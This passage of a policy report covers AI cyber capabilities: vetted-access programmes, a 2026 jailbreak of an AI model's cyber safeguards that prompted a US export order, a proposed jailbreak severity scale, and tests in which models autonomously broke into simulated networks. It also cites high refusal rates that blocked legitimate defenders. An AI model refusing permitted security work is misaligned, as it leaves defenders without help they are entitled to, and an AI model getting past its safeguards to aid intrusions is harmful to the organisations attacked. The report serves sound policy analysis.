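The checks can also obstruct legitimate security work. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported in August that many defenders faced high refusal rates across the leading models. When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June, Dianne Penn, its head of product management for research, admitted in Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) that the company was deliberately conservative and would divert some legitimate security work away from the model.

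Approval reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it. In OpenAI's own test, GPT-5.5-Cyber failed on more than four in ten of the advanced requests, even though its users had passed what was then the company's strictest vetting. Anthropic warns members that they may still get refusals for work their tier allows.

A blocked OpenAI user can send Support the exact message, the time and a redacted description of the task. Anthropic advises blocked users to check first that an administrator has assigned them access and that the work falls within their tier. Applicants rejected by Anthropic can apply again after seven days, preferably with better evidence. Neither company's rules mention an appeal to an outside body, which is normal for a software subscription. But Anthropic reserves the right to withdraw access at its sole discretion, and a testing firm that loses the model may be unable to finish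 work it has promised clients.

Anthropic's two-day target for Defense Access would have been better for Hugging Face after its break-in than no route at all, but intruders can do a lot of damage in two days.

It is hard to judge how common either kind of error is. Neither company's programme rules include figures for applications approved or refused, approved users wrongly blocked, or accounts removed for misuse. OpenAI's completion rates come from a test it designed, and Anthropic's review times are targets. Both companies could report totals for each tier without telling criminals how to pass the checks. The share of detected misuse that came from approved accounts would be particularly useful, because it would show whether vetting was letting in the wrong people.

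### What the companies learn about defenders

To use these programmes, defenders have to share identity documents and, more sensitively, the contents of their sessions with the model. These can include a client's source code, a map of its network and a working exploit for an unfixed flaw. Anthropic requires data retention to detect misuse, so it holds such material for many organisations at once. An intruder who reached those records would learn how to break into other people's systems.

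Anthropic plans to let eligible organisations keep the data in cloud systems they control, under a scheme called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. Until then, organisations already exempt from retention for Fable or Mythos models can use the programme for internal work without retention. Amazon's Bedrock service doesn't yet support the human review that Anthropic normally requires, so the programme is available there only to exempt organisations. Oddly, this means that Anthropic admits only the customers there whose data it can inspect least. It may know those customers well, but the exemption weakens the argument that retention is essential.

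Approval for Daybreak does not exempt anyone from OpenAI's data retention rules. An organisation that already has an exemption can use GPT-6 Cyber only after setting up what OpenAI calls Private Safety Processing. In April, OpenAI had warned that it might limit its permissive models where it could not see how people used them.

A provider that can see more is more likely to notice a stolen account, but its clients have to trust it more, so no arrangement fully satisfies both sides. In practice, the hospital can ask its testers what they will send to the model before the test begins.

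### Who gets in and who decides

OpenAI initially offered broader access than Anthropic. In February it checked individuals automatically, when Anthropic had no comparable public route to its strongest model, and wrote that defensive capabilities should not be "concentrated in the hands of a few". On 3 September, in *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*, OpenAI announced $1 billion for essential services, far more than the credits Anthropic had offered. The two companies' totals aren't directly comparable, because OpenAI's covers training and technical support as well as subsidised access.

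Individuals who join Anthropic's Defense Access can now use Mythos 5.2 with loosened safeguards, while OpenAI's Blue tier does not loosen safeguards on the company's newest general models. For organisations, OpenAI's Red tier is probably easier to roll out widely, because its rules contain no stated user limit.

Anthropic is more open than OpenAI about what it checks. A firm can read Anthropic's list of evidence and judge roughly whether it qualifies, although matching the list does not guarantee approval. OpenAI considers identity, risk, intended use and an applicant's ability to strengthen the broader security ecosystem. The last criterion is vague and likely to favour companies that are already well known. It also falls short of the "clear, objective criteria" that OpenAI promised in April.

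Both companies make most access decisions themselves, and these decisions have commercial effects. According to Axios, organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. The security firms that apply often compete with one another, so approving one puts the others at a disadvantage. Some also compete with the provider. Anthropic sells Claude Security and decides which other companies may build security products on the same models. It accepts applications only for products whose users can't direct the model or see its raw output. There is a safety reason for this, since a user who receives only a patch can't steer the model towards an attack. It would still be better if someone without a competing product reviewed the rejected applications.

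Anthropic describes a role for the US government only in its Specialized Access tier, and OpenAI's Daybreak rules mention no such role. The government may know things about an applicant that a company can't find out. But its intelligence agencies and military also break into foreign systems, and a foreign grid operator has to explain in its application which attacks it wants to test. Anthropic doesn't say how much of the application officials see. A foreign operator might reasonably decide not to apply.

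### Researchers without an employer, and those abroad

Independent researchers find many of the flaws that vendors fix, but OpenAI and Anthropic both admit them only at the lowest tier. Anthropic's Defense Access is open to bug-bounty hunters (people who look for flaws in return for rewards) and volunteer maintainers, but they need a paid plan, a physical identity document and a phone with a camera. OpenAI requires individuals to be at least 18, which excludes talented teenagers below that age. Researchers who publish under a pseudonym for their safety must give the provider their real name.

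The limit on their work may be a bigger obstacle. Defense Access covers checking whether a flaw is real, while exploit development requires Red Team Access, which only organisations can get. Writing an exploit is often the best way to show a doubtful vendor that a flaw is real, and Anthropic doesn't explain exactly where checking ends and exploit development begins. A researcher could register a company and build up a record, but that takes money and up to a year.

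One argument for restricting access to organisations is that they have contracts and a reputation to lose, and the provider can hold them responsible for their staff. But an individual may be easier to identify than an employee using a company account, because a passport check ties the account to one person. Anthropic could let individuals with several published CVE credits develop exploits for software on their own machines, since they have a stronger record of security research than some of the small firms that qualify.

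Researchers in some countries may not qualify at all. An earlier October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* listed grounds for refusing an organisation, including the legal environment where it operates, the risk that it would pass the capability on, and the risk that someone could compel it to share its access. Anthropic also said it would be more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law-enforcement customers. It named no countries, so applicants can't tell in advance whether their location rules them out.

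The concern about compulsion is sound, because a company's honesty matters little if a government can order it to hand over its account. But the rule also keeps out researchers whose work protects people elsewhere. A researcher in Shenzhen could find the same flaw in the hospital's web server as one in Boston, and a researcher whom Anthropic refuses can still look for it with an open-weight model. Anthropic said in October that it was working with the US government to make more organisations eligible for Specialized Access, including some outside the United States, but it gave no date.

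## The June 2026 order that took two models offline

An export control requires a company to get a government licence before it sends certain goods or knowledge abroad. In June 2026 the US government imposed one on Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and Anthropic turned both models off for every customer. Governments first tried to control attack software this way in 2013, and security researchers spent years getting those controls narrowed.

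### The controls on intrusion software

During the Arab Spring, it emerged that repressive governments were spying on dissidents with software from Western companies. In response, Britain and France asked the Wassenaar Arrangement, about 40 countries that coordinate their export controls, to add "intrusion software" to its control list, which it did in 2013. Hinck (2018) explains in *Wassenaar Export Controls on Surveillance Tools* that the list binds a country only once that country writes it into its own law.

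The definition covered software that avoids detection or defeats a computer's protections, and that either takes or alters data or makes a program run instructions from outside. Many exploits fit that description. The negotiators controlled the tools that generate, operate or deliver intrusion software, and the technical knowledge needed to develop it, but left the software itself uncontrolled so that researchers could keep exchanging exploits.

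Researchers objected that this distinction did not protect them. Bratus, Capelis and colleagues (2014), in *Why Wassenaar Arrangement's Definitions of Intrusion Software and Controlled Items Put Security...*, gave the example of Detours, a Microsoft library that programmers use to repair and monitor running software. Detours fitted the definition because it changes the path a program takes. They also pointed out that the new rules controlled tools that find flaws and generate exploits, which researchers share to learn from each other. They proposed controlling software that secretly sends data out of a computer, because surveillance depends on that step.

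In May 2015 the US Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have required licences for commercial penetration-testing products, and potentially for any exploit sent abroad. A tester who found a flaw in a German company's web server might have needed a licence to show the company how an attack worked. The department received almost 300 comments, and many commenters said the rule would cripple legitimate research. It dropped the proposal, and the United States asked the other Wassenaar members to change the text. They refused in 2016 but agreed in December 2017 to exempt knowledge shared for vulnerability disclosure or incident response, and to limit the control on tools more closely to those that command intrusion software.

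The American version, *Information Security Controls* (2021), published in the Federal Register, requires no licence for exports to most destinations. The main exceptions are embargoed countries, many foreign governments and some private buyers in countries such as China and Russia. An exporter also needs a licence if it has reason to know that someone will use the tool on a system without the owner's permission.

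These rules don't cover many of the best-known tools. The *EAR 'cyber rule' FAQs* (2022) from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) confirm that the rules apply neither to published software nor to exploits themselves. Metasploit is exempt because anyone can download it, and Cobalt Strike falls under the encryption rules instead. A developer can even avoid the licence requirement by publishing a tool for everyone. This limit makes sense for export law, since a licence can't control what is already on the internet, but it doesn't help developers decide whether to publish.

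### Eighteen days in June

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that set up voluntary testing of advanced models before release. A week later Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and the less restricted Mythos 5 to a small number of Glasswing partners. A person close to Anthropic said the government had tested Fable 5 beforehand and approved its release, according to a Reuters report in Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

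Amazon researchers then found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. The Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, met White House officials, including the Treasury secretary. The officials decided to cut off access, and Trump approved.

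Anthropic received the order at 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June. Gizmodo's *Feds' legal basis for ban on Anthropic's most powerful models looks increasingly shaky* reports that the company had less than 90 minutes to comply. The order required a licence before any foreign national could use either model, whether abroad, in the United States or on Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality, so it switched both models off worldwide. Many customers had built the models into their own products, so checking the people who logged in would not have been enough. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, warned that a foreign employee could reach the models indirectly through a company's automated tools.

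Pressure to lift the order built quickly. More than 80 security executives and experts signed an open letter against it that weekend, and on Monday 15 June Anthropic's engineers met officials at the Commerce Department. On 18 June four members of the House of Representatives from both parties sent the department twelve questions. On 23 June an Anthropic customer sued.

On 26 June Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, allowed a list of trusted organisations to use Mythos 5 again. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) puts their number at more than 100, all American. The exemption also covered foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic, but the letter granting it did not mention Fable 5. Mythos 5 therefore came back first despite having fewer safeguards, which was understandable because the government knew who would be using it.

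Lutnick withdrew the order on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks and deal with them, work with the government on protocols for current and future models, and report malicious activity, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls, and Spencer Fane, another law firm, titled its analysis *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026).

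Before the withdrawal, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested both Fable 5's original safeguards and a new version. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic writes that CAISI's researchers agreed both were "extraordinarily strong". If that is accurate, the department's own testers thought highly of the safeguards whose failure had prompted the order.

### Is using a model an export?

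The order was an "is-informed" letter, which the Commerce Department uses to tell one company, usually in confidence, that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of transaction. The requirement applies immediately, without the public comments that changed the 2015 rule. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that the department regularly sends such letters to companies that export chips or chip-making equipment to China. Those letters concern specific customers, while this one covered every foreign national in the world.

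The order could cover people inside the United States because of a rule on "deemed exports". If a company releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign national in the country, the law treats this as an export to that person's country. The rule doesn't apply to permanent residents. Suppose the hospital in the earlier example is American and its tester is a Canadian on a temporary work visa. Under the June order, Anthropic would have needed a licence to let the tester query Fable 5 from the hospital's office.

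Whether the law allows this depends on what counts as a release. BIS's *§ 734.15 Release* defines it as an inspection or exchange that gives a foreign person the technology or source code. The tester would see Fable 5's answer but not its weights or code. The Harvard Law Review blog essay *Is Access to Fable an Export?* therefore calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat the answer as a release of the model. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) adds that BIS had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to bring remote access under the controls, which suggests its members thought the department lacked that power.

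The deemed-export rule exempts finished programs even though a programmer can partly reconstruct source code from them. That weakens one reply the government could make, that someone who collects enough answers can use them to train a similar model. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) suggests instead that an individual answer might be controlled technology if it contains information needed to build a controlled attack tool. This argument fits the danger better, because an intruder can use an exploit without the model that wrote it. However, the letter restricted the models and not particular answers, and the intrusion-software rules exempt much of what a defender would ask for.

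The letter also relied on a rule about military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the government some factual basis for fearing such users, but says nobody had used the rule to require licences worldwide. The customer that sued, Legion LegalTech, which has employees in Canada, argued that the order exceeded the department's powers. The department withdrew the order a week later, leaving the question unsettled.

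### How serious was the jailbreak?

David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, publicly gave the government's side. As Rozenshtein recounts it, Sacks said a "highly credible trusted partner" had demonstrated a jailbreak that enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". Sacks said the government asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and reluctantly issued the order as a last resort after Anthropic refused.

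Anthropic gave a different account on the day of the order in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It said that the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak and that the letter contained no details. That lack of detail would make the jailbreak hard to fix, but Anthropic also said it had reviewed a demonstration and the report it believed was behind the order. The public record doesn't show how much Anthropic knew when the government asked it to act.

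The government's reasons were also unclear in other ways. Lutnick's letter did not mention cybersecurity, according to Gizmodo. Fixing the jailbreak would not have addressed another concern reported by Semafor, that Anthropic had given Mythos to partners too closely linked to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecoms company.

Anthropic's main defence was that the jailbreak had produced nothing new. In the Amazon report, Fable 5 identified several software flaws and wrote code demonstrating one of them. Anthropic tested other models on the same flaws and found that many weaker ones, including Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify them. Every model it tried could write the demonstration code, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's small models.

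Outside opinions matter here because Anthropic was testing a claim against its own product. Katie Moussouris, who had helped negotiate the Wassenaar exemptions, read the Amazon paper and supported Anthropic. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she writes that the researchers had obtained ordinary defensive work: finding flaws, fixing them and checking the fixes. But Anthropic had chosen to show her the paper, and she believed no other outside expert had read it. The open letter quoted in CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don't think Anthropic's Fable 5 presents a unique threat* says Mythos-class models "are not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws. Its signatories knew such models from their daily work, but Moussouris says the signatories she knew had not seen the paper either.

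Even if Anthropic's comparison is right, it shows only what the Amazon researchers got from Fable 5, not the most that anyone could have got with the same technique. A better test would try the technique on flaws that only a model like Mythos 5 can find. Anthropic says the technique exposed no ability to find such flaws, but its account doesn't describe a test of this kind.

Anthropic argues that the jailbreak reached only what it calls the safety margin. The company had set Fable 5's classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, so that fewer dangerous ones would get through. A user could get past the classifiers without reaching anything dangerous. During the shutdown Anthropic trained another classifier, which it says blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, though that figure doesn't cover other techniques. The new classifier also blocks more harmless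 requests during routine coding, but Anthropic hasn't said how many. Moussouris had warned that any fix would make the model less useful to defenders, and to some extent this one did.

### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

The two sides had no shared way to judge how serious the jailbreak was. After Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published a draft of the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The scale has four criteria and runs from 0 (informational) through low, medium and high to 4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below.

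| Criterion | Lower score | Higher score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | The attacker could do the same with existing tools | The output is expert-level or greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences |
| Breadth | The technique works on only one flaw | It works on many targets and kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | It takes skilled prompting and many attempts | It works on the first or second attempt |
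| Discoverability | It took months of specialist work, or a trusted finder is keeping it secret | It is public or very easy to find |

The evaluator adds the four scores to get a minimum level. Anthropic doesn't allow evaluators to lower this level, but they can raise it if, for example, the jailbreak has already revealed a critical flaw in widely used software. If the capability gain is zero, the level is CJS-0 whatever the other scores would have been.

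Anthropic illustrates this rule with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in a widely used logging program that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that made a model reveal Log4Shell when no other tool could find it would have been serious, because it would have given an attacker a way into a huge number of systems. The same jailbreak would score zero today, because every scanner detects the flaw and the attacker would gain nothing from the model's answer.

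The June dispute depends almost entirely on this comparison. If any public model could produce everything the jailbreak did, the jailbreak rated CJS-0 and there was little reason to turn Fable 5 off. If the jailbreak could also unlock abilities that only Mythos 5 has, its score could have been high. The scale would have shown both sides which test to run, though it would not have resolved the disagreement by itself.

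Comparing a jailbreak with available tools makes sense when deciding how to respond to it, since blocking help that an attacker can get elsewhere protects few people. The comparison is less useful for judging overall danger. When one company releases a capable model with weak safeguards, similar jailbreaks in other companies' models score lower, although nobody is safer. The claim that a newly published attack agent adds little risk has the same weakness. A government would also need to decide whether the abilities everyone already has are acceptable.

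It also matters who does the scoring. Anthropic has an interest in low scores for Fable 5, and choosing which tools count as "existing" leaves room for judgement. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, proposes giving the job to CAISI and the National Security Agency. They would reproduce each reported jailbreak, try it on other companies' models and assess its severity, and the government would match its response to their assessment. The paper's four criteria largely overlap with Anthropic's, but one also covers whether the jailbreak works only for a single exchange or also when the model works as an agent over a long task. This is a useful addition because an intrusion takes many steps.

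Neither proposal specifies what score would justify taking a model offline, although an agreed threshold is what would have helped most on 12 June. Anthropic promises to start fixing the most severe jailbreaks immediately, and CNAS lists possible responses ranging from a patch to a complete shutdown.

### Requests, voluntary tests and European law

The executive order of 2 June is much gentler. As Sobhan describes it, developers may offer their most advanced models to the government for up to 30 days before giving them to trusted partners. Anthropic had worked with the government while officials developed this approach. After the June order, it also promised to give officials earlier access to both models and safeguards, assign engineers to help with their tests, provide computing power and tell them about significant jailbreaks.

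OpenAI made a similar concession on 26 June, when it limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request and told officials who they were. It called this a short-term step and expected a wider release within weeks. Altman wrote that it "isn't quite the process that we think is optimal". OpenAI had no order to challenge in court, and the request would have been hard to refuse two weeks after its main competitor had lost its two best models. The government got a staged release without having to give a legal basis for it or publish its reasons.

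The Next Web reported in August 2026 that since 2 August the European Commission has been able to inspect general-purpose AI models, restrict their access to the European market and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers come from a published law, the AI Act, so companies can at least read their obligations. But they apply only to the European market, whereas the American letter took two models offline everywhere, including in Europe. Some European lawmakers called this a "kill switch" and said it showed that Europe needed its own AI. Christakis, in *The Anthropic episode*, disagrees that the order was aimed at Europe and thinks it may have reflected a legitimate security concern.

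### Should a government be able to stop a release?

A company that sells a model profits from releasing it, while the victims of an attack may never have been its customers. Anthropic may well have been right about Fable 5's safeguards, but an evaluator with no money at stake would be more credible. A government may also have secret intelligence about what foreign agencies are trying to do that a company can't take into account. Temporarily shutting down a hosted model can be a reasonable precaution because the provider can reverse it, unlike a theft of hospital records.

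Anthropic accepts much of this argument. In its statement protesting the order, it said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law. Two days before the order, Amodei had called for mandatory outside testing. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, also told CyberScoop that restrictions on exporting frontier models might sometimes be justified, but he wanted Congress to set the rules.

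After the June order, other developers could not tell whether their own models were at risk. The House members asked whether the Commerce Department had judged every model, including open-weight ones, by the same standard, and what Anthropic would have to do to get the order lifted (Rep. Liccardo's office, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). Without published criteria, a developer whose model resembled Fable 5 could only guess how strong its safeguards had to be.

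Secret criteria also make it hard to rule out favouritism. Earlier in the year, Anthropic refused to let the US military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the government put the company on a national security blacklist. Rozenshtein notes that officials reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar hacking abilities, and that the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, publicly celebrated the order. None of this proves that the government acted out of spite, but it could have answered the suspicion by showing that it had tested GPT-5.5 the same way.

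Nationality was also a poor measure of risk. Under the letter's terms, an American criminal would have kept access, while the Canadian tester would have lost it, as would Anthropic's foreign engineers, some of whom might have been needed to repair the safeguards. In practice everyone lost access, including defenders who had been using Mythos 5 to find flaws. Nobody has shown that the order prevented an attack, though a prevented attack would be hard to detect.

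The order may also harm jailbreak research. Companies normally want outsiders to report weaknesses in their safeguards, and Anthropic has since opened a reporting programme for Fable 5. If one report can get a product withdrawn within days, a company has more reason to limit who tests it, and a competitor has more reason to send its findings to the government first. A published scale with a fixed time for repairs would reduce both incentives.

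Published criteria take time to develop, which is the strongest objection to them. The Commerce Department took more than six years to turn its 2015 proposal into the 2021 rule, and no government could wait that long to act on a dangerous jailbreak. But the public comments of 2015 revealed a serious mistake before the rule took effect. Congress could allow emergency orders that expire after, say, two weeks unless the government gives the developer its evidence and an independent tester confirms that the jailbreak exceeds a published level of severity. Officials could publish the severity score and the models used for comparison while keeping the jailbreak secret.

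## How soon other models catch up, and what open weights change

How serious the Fable 5 jailbreak was depended on what people could already do with other models, and that changes every few months. A restricted model's head start ends when attackers can use a substitute, which may come from a rival company or a developer that publishes its models' weights. The best public evidence on how long this takes comes from tests that put many models through the same simulated attacks.

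### The Last Ones

AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, gives models two kinds of cyber test. Narrow tasks test one skill at a time, such as exploiting a web application or taking apart a compiled program. Cyber ranges are simulated networks in which a model must carry out a whole attack. One range, The Last Ones, imitates a company network of about 20 machines. The attack takes 32 steps, from first exploring the network to taking it over, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours.

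Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the range. In April 2026 it did so in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model. It failed on a second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an industrial control system. AISI warned against concluding that the model was bad at attacking such systems, because it had got stuck in the ordinary IT part of the network.

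Within weeks, AISI found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about as good as Mythos Preview. According to gentic.news, GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 2 of 10 attempts. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* gives its average on expert-level narrow tasks as 71.4%, against 68.6% for Mythos Preview, 52.4% for GPT-5.4 and 48.6% for Claude Opus 4.7. The 2.8-point gap between the top two means little, because Mythos Preview's own score was about 4 points higher in April, when AISI put it at 73% on expert tasks.

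In May AISI tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10, according to *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026). Even these results don't clearly put it ahead of GPT-5.5, because two equally capable models given ten attempts each would differ by at least 6 to 2 about one time in six. GPT-5.5's count is also uncertain, because *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* gives it three successes. That figure may be for GPT-5.5-Cyber, which appears in the AISI chart that The Decoder reprinted. Epoch AI's broader index is better evidence that Anthropic's model was ahead.

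Because GPT-5.5 was public, anyone who got past its safeguards would have had much of the ability that Anthropic was withholding. The partners' lead over GPT-5.5 therefore lasted only weeks, and after that depended on how well OpenAI's safeguards worked.

### A hardened network with nobody watching

The Last Ones has weak security and contains flaws that its designers planted. AISI has since built harder ranges in consultation with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes the hardest so far, Zero Energy, as a company network whose design had undergone a security review. Nobody planted a way in, so a model has to find an attack that the designers missed.

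On 1 December AISI announced that GPT-6.2 Astra had solved Zero Energy in all 12 runs. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra solved it 11 times before an unrelated infrastructure fault stopped the twelfth run. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had made the main model of its vetted-access programme in August, never solved it. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) puts the median cost of a GPT-6.2 Astra run at $168. The quickest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

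AISI turned off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results don't show what a member of the public could do with the same models. A set-up error also gave the models more access at the start than AISI had intended. GPT-5.6 Sol presumably had the same advantage and still failed every time, so the error alone can't explain the result. AISI would have to repeat the test without the error to find out how much it helped. Twelve successes in a row show that the model could reliably break into this network, but they are much weaker evidence about other networks.

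AISI's earlier ranges had no security team watching, which is their most important omission. Models faced no penalty for actions that would set off an alarm, so the ranges tested whether a model could find a route through a network and follow it to the end, but not whether someone would notice and stop it halfway. In the hospital from the earlier example, staff who saw an unfamiliar program scanning every machine could disconnect the computer it was running on. The earlier ranges also begin when the attacker already has access to the network, so they don't test whether a model can get in.

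The NCSC wrote in November that the attack agents criminals currently use are noisy and easy to detect, though it expects this could change if developers start to build for stealth. But detection helps an organisation only if somebody responds. The intruders in Ireland's health service spent weeks moving between hospitals before they demanded a ransom, but an attack that takes five or six hours could begin after the staff go home and finish before they return. Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the NCSC responded to the December result by telling organisations to reassess their resilience now.

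In the illustration of attacker cost, an attack became profitable when an agent cut the cost of the work on each target to $200. The median Zero Energy run cost less than that, but this covers only the use of the model. A criminal would also have to pay for the first access to the network and for the extortion afterwards.

OpenAI rates both Astra models as Critical for cyber capability, and AISI considers its result consistent with that rating. A model qualifies as Critical if it can either develop working zero-day exploits for many hardened, critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal. Zero Energy tests something close to the second condition, though in a simulation.

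### How many months behind are open models?

AISI estimates how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones by matching each open-weight model with a closed model that got similar results, then counting the months between their releases. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), its first published comparison of this kind, covers two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. Each model had five attempts at each of 70 narrow tasks and ten runs on The Last Ones. The main estimate is a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten months in AISI's unpublished 2025 tests.

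Other estimates are similar. *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models* (Figueiredo, 2026) quotes AISI official Andrew Strait as saying in June that open models might be only five to seven months behind. Lyptus Research, in a study covered by The Decoder, put the lag at about 5.7 months on 291 tasks. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives a lag of four to eight months on general benchmarks, using data from outside AISI.

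| Who measured | Open models | Test | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, 2025 | Models released from January to September | Cyber tests | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Narrow cyber tasks | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | The Last Ones | Just under 7 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Narrow cyber tasks | 5 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | DeepSeek V4-Pro | The Last Ones | More than 7 months |
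| Lyptus Research | Open models in general | Cyber tasks | About 5.7 months |
| Outside data used by AISI | Open models in general | General benchmarks | 4 to 8 months |

AISI's headline fits GLM-5.2 but makes DeepSeek V4-Pro sound more capable than it is. On The Last Ones, DeepSeek's model did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out seven months earlier and was not among the best closed models even then. General benchmarks, and even narrow cyber tasks, are a poor basis for estimating this lag, because a model can do each part of an attack fairly well and still fail to put the parts together. But AISI treats the ranges as weaker evidence because it has only a few of them. It also can't tell whether a model that stalls lacks the hacking skill for the next step or has lost track of a long plan.

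Lyptus measured how long a person would need for the tasks a model can complete, and found that this time had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. A 5.7-month lag means the best open model can handle attack tasks about half as long as those the best closed model can handle.

These figures describe how far closed models had got when an open model reached a given level, but they don't predict when an open model will reach the next one. If the four-to-seven-month lag had continued, an open model would have matched Mythos Preview between early August and early November 2026. AISI warned against this projection because Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were among the largest jumps it had seen, and open models might not repeat them. The December test shows how large such jumps can be. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every run on Zero Energy, and its successor solved it every time. An open model a few months behind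 may therefore perform almost as well as the leading closed model, or fail completely at a task the closed model always solves.

The July estimates are also getting old, because they predate the release of Kimi K3's weights and newer models such as Kimi K3.1 Pro and GLM-5.3. But even the slow end of the range would have left little time for repairs, since most of the flaws that Anthropic had reported to open-source maintainers by late May still had no known fix in November.

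### Why the lag may be shorter in practice

Open models are cheap enough for an attacker to make many attempts. At advertised prices, a full-length AISI range run cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could run DeepSeek's model about 70 times for the price of one Opus run. On narrow tasks that Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro both solved every time, Opus cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek cost $0.28. Repeated attempts help when failure is partly due to chance, but they won't help much if the model stalls at the same step every time. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 only as far as step 11 of 32.

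A better harness can help other models catch up. *Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking* (Constantin, 2026) reports that when Booz Allen, an American defence contractor, set 18 models to break into a live network, only Claude Mythos finished, but a cheap harness then closed the gap. AISI did not tune its own set-up for the open models and thinks it slightly underestimated them. AgentFlow found flaws in Chrome using the open-weight Kimi K2.5, which also suggests that someone with enough money can get more from an open model than a standard test shows.

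Hardware requirements also lengthen the lag for some attackers. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, points out that the months between two release dates differ from the time a particular group needs to get a model working. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, and its developer, the Chinese company Moonshot, recommends running it on at least 64 accelerators (AI chips). A government can afford that, but the French-speaking operator who couldn't find his own output files would have to rent the model from a company that hosts it.

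### What changes when the weights are public

A developer that publishes a model's weights permanently gives up the controls a hosting company has, such as monitoring users and turning the model off. Users can also alter the safeguards that come with the model. AISI found that the safeguards on recent open models barely hindered its tests.

Some control over open models remains in practice. Hosting companies can close the accounts of people who rent an open model, though those people can move to another host or, with a smaller model, to their own machines. The larger of OpenAI's two open-weight gpt-oss models, published in August 2025, runs on a single 80-gigabyte chip. Built-in refusals also put off some casual users, and Commey argues for keeping them because they can reduce casual misuse even if a skilled attacker would remove them.

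One benefit of open weights for defenders is privacy. After its break-in, Hugging Face turned to the open-weight model GLM-5.2 to analyse more than 17,000 recorded attacker actions and work out which credentials the intruder had reached. The team ran the model on the company's own machines, so the evidence never left the company. Hugging Face recommended that organisations keep a vetted model of their own as a fallback for work that hosted models reject, but it didn't conclude that hosted models should drop their safeguards.

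An organisation with its own copy of a model also doesn't depend on the provider. A company that had built its security checks on Fable 5 lost them on the evening of 12 June, while a company with a downloaded model could keep running its checks. The US government seems to see the same risk. Commey recounts that a presidential memorandum that month allowed national-security agencies to adapt open-source systems and told them to prevent vendors from unilaterally disabling systems they depend on.

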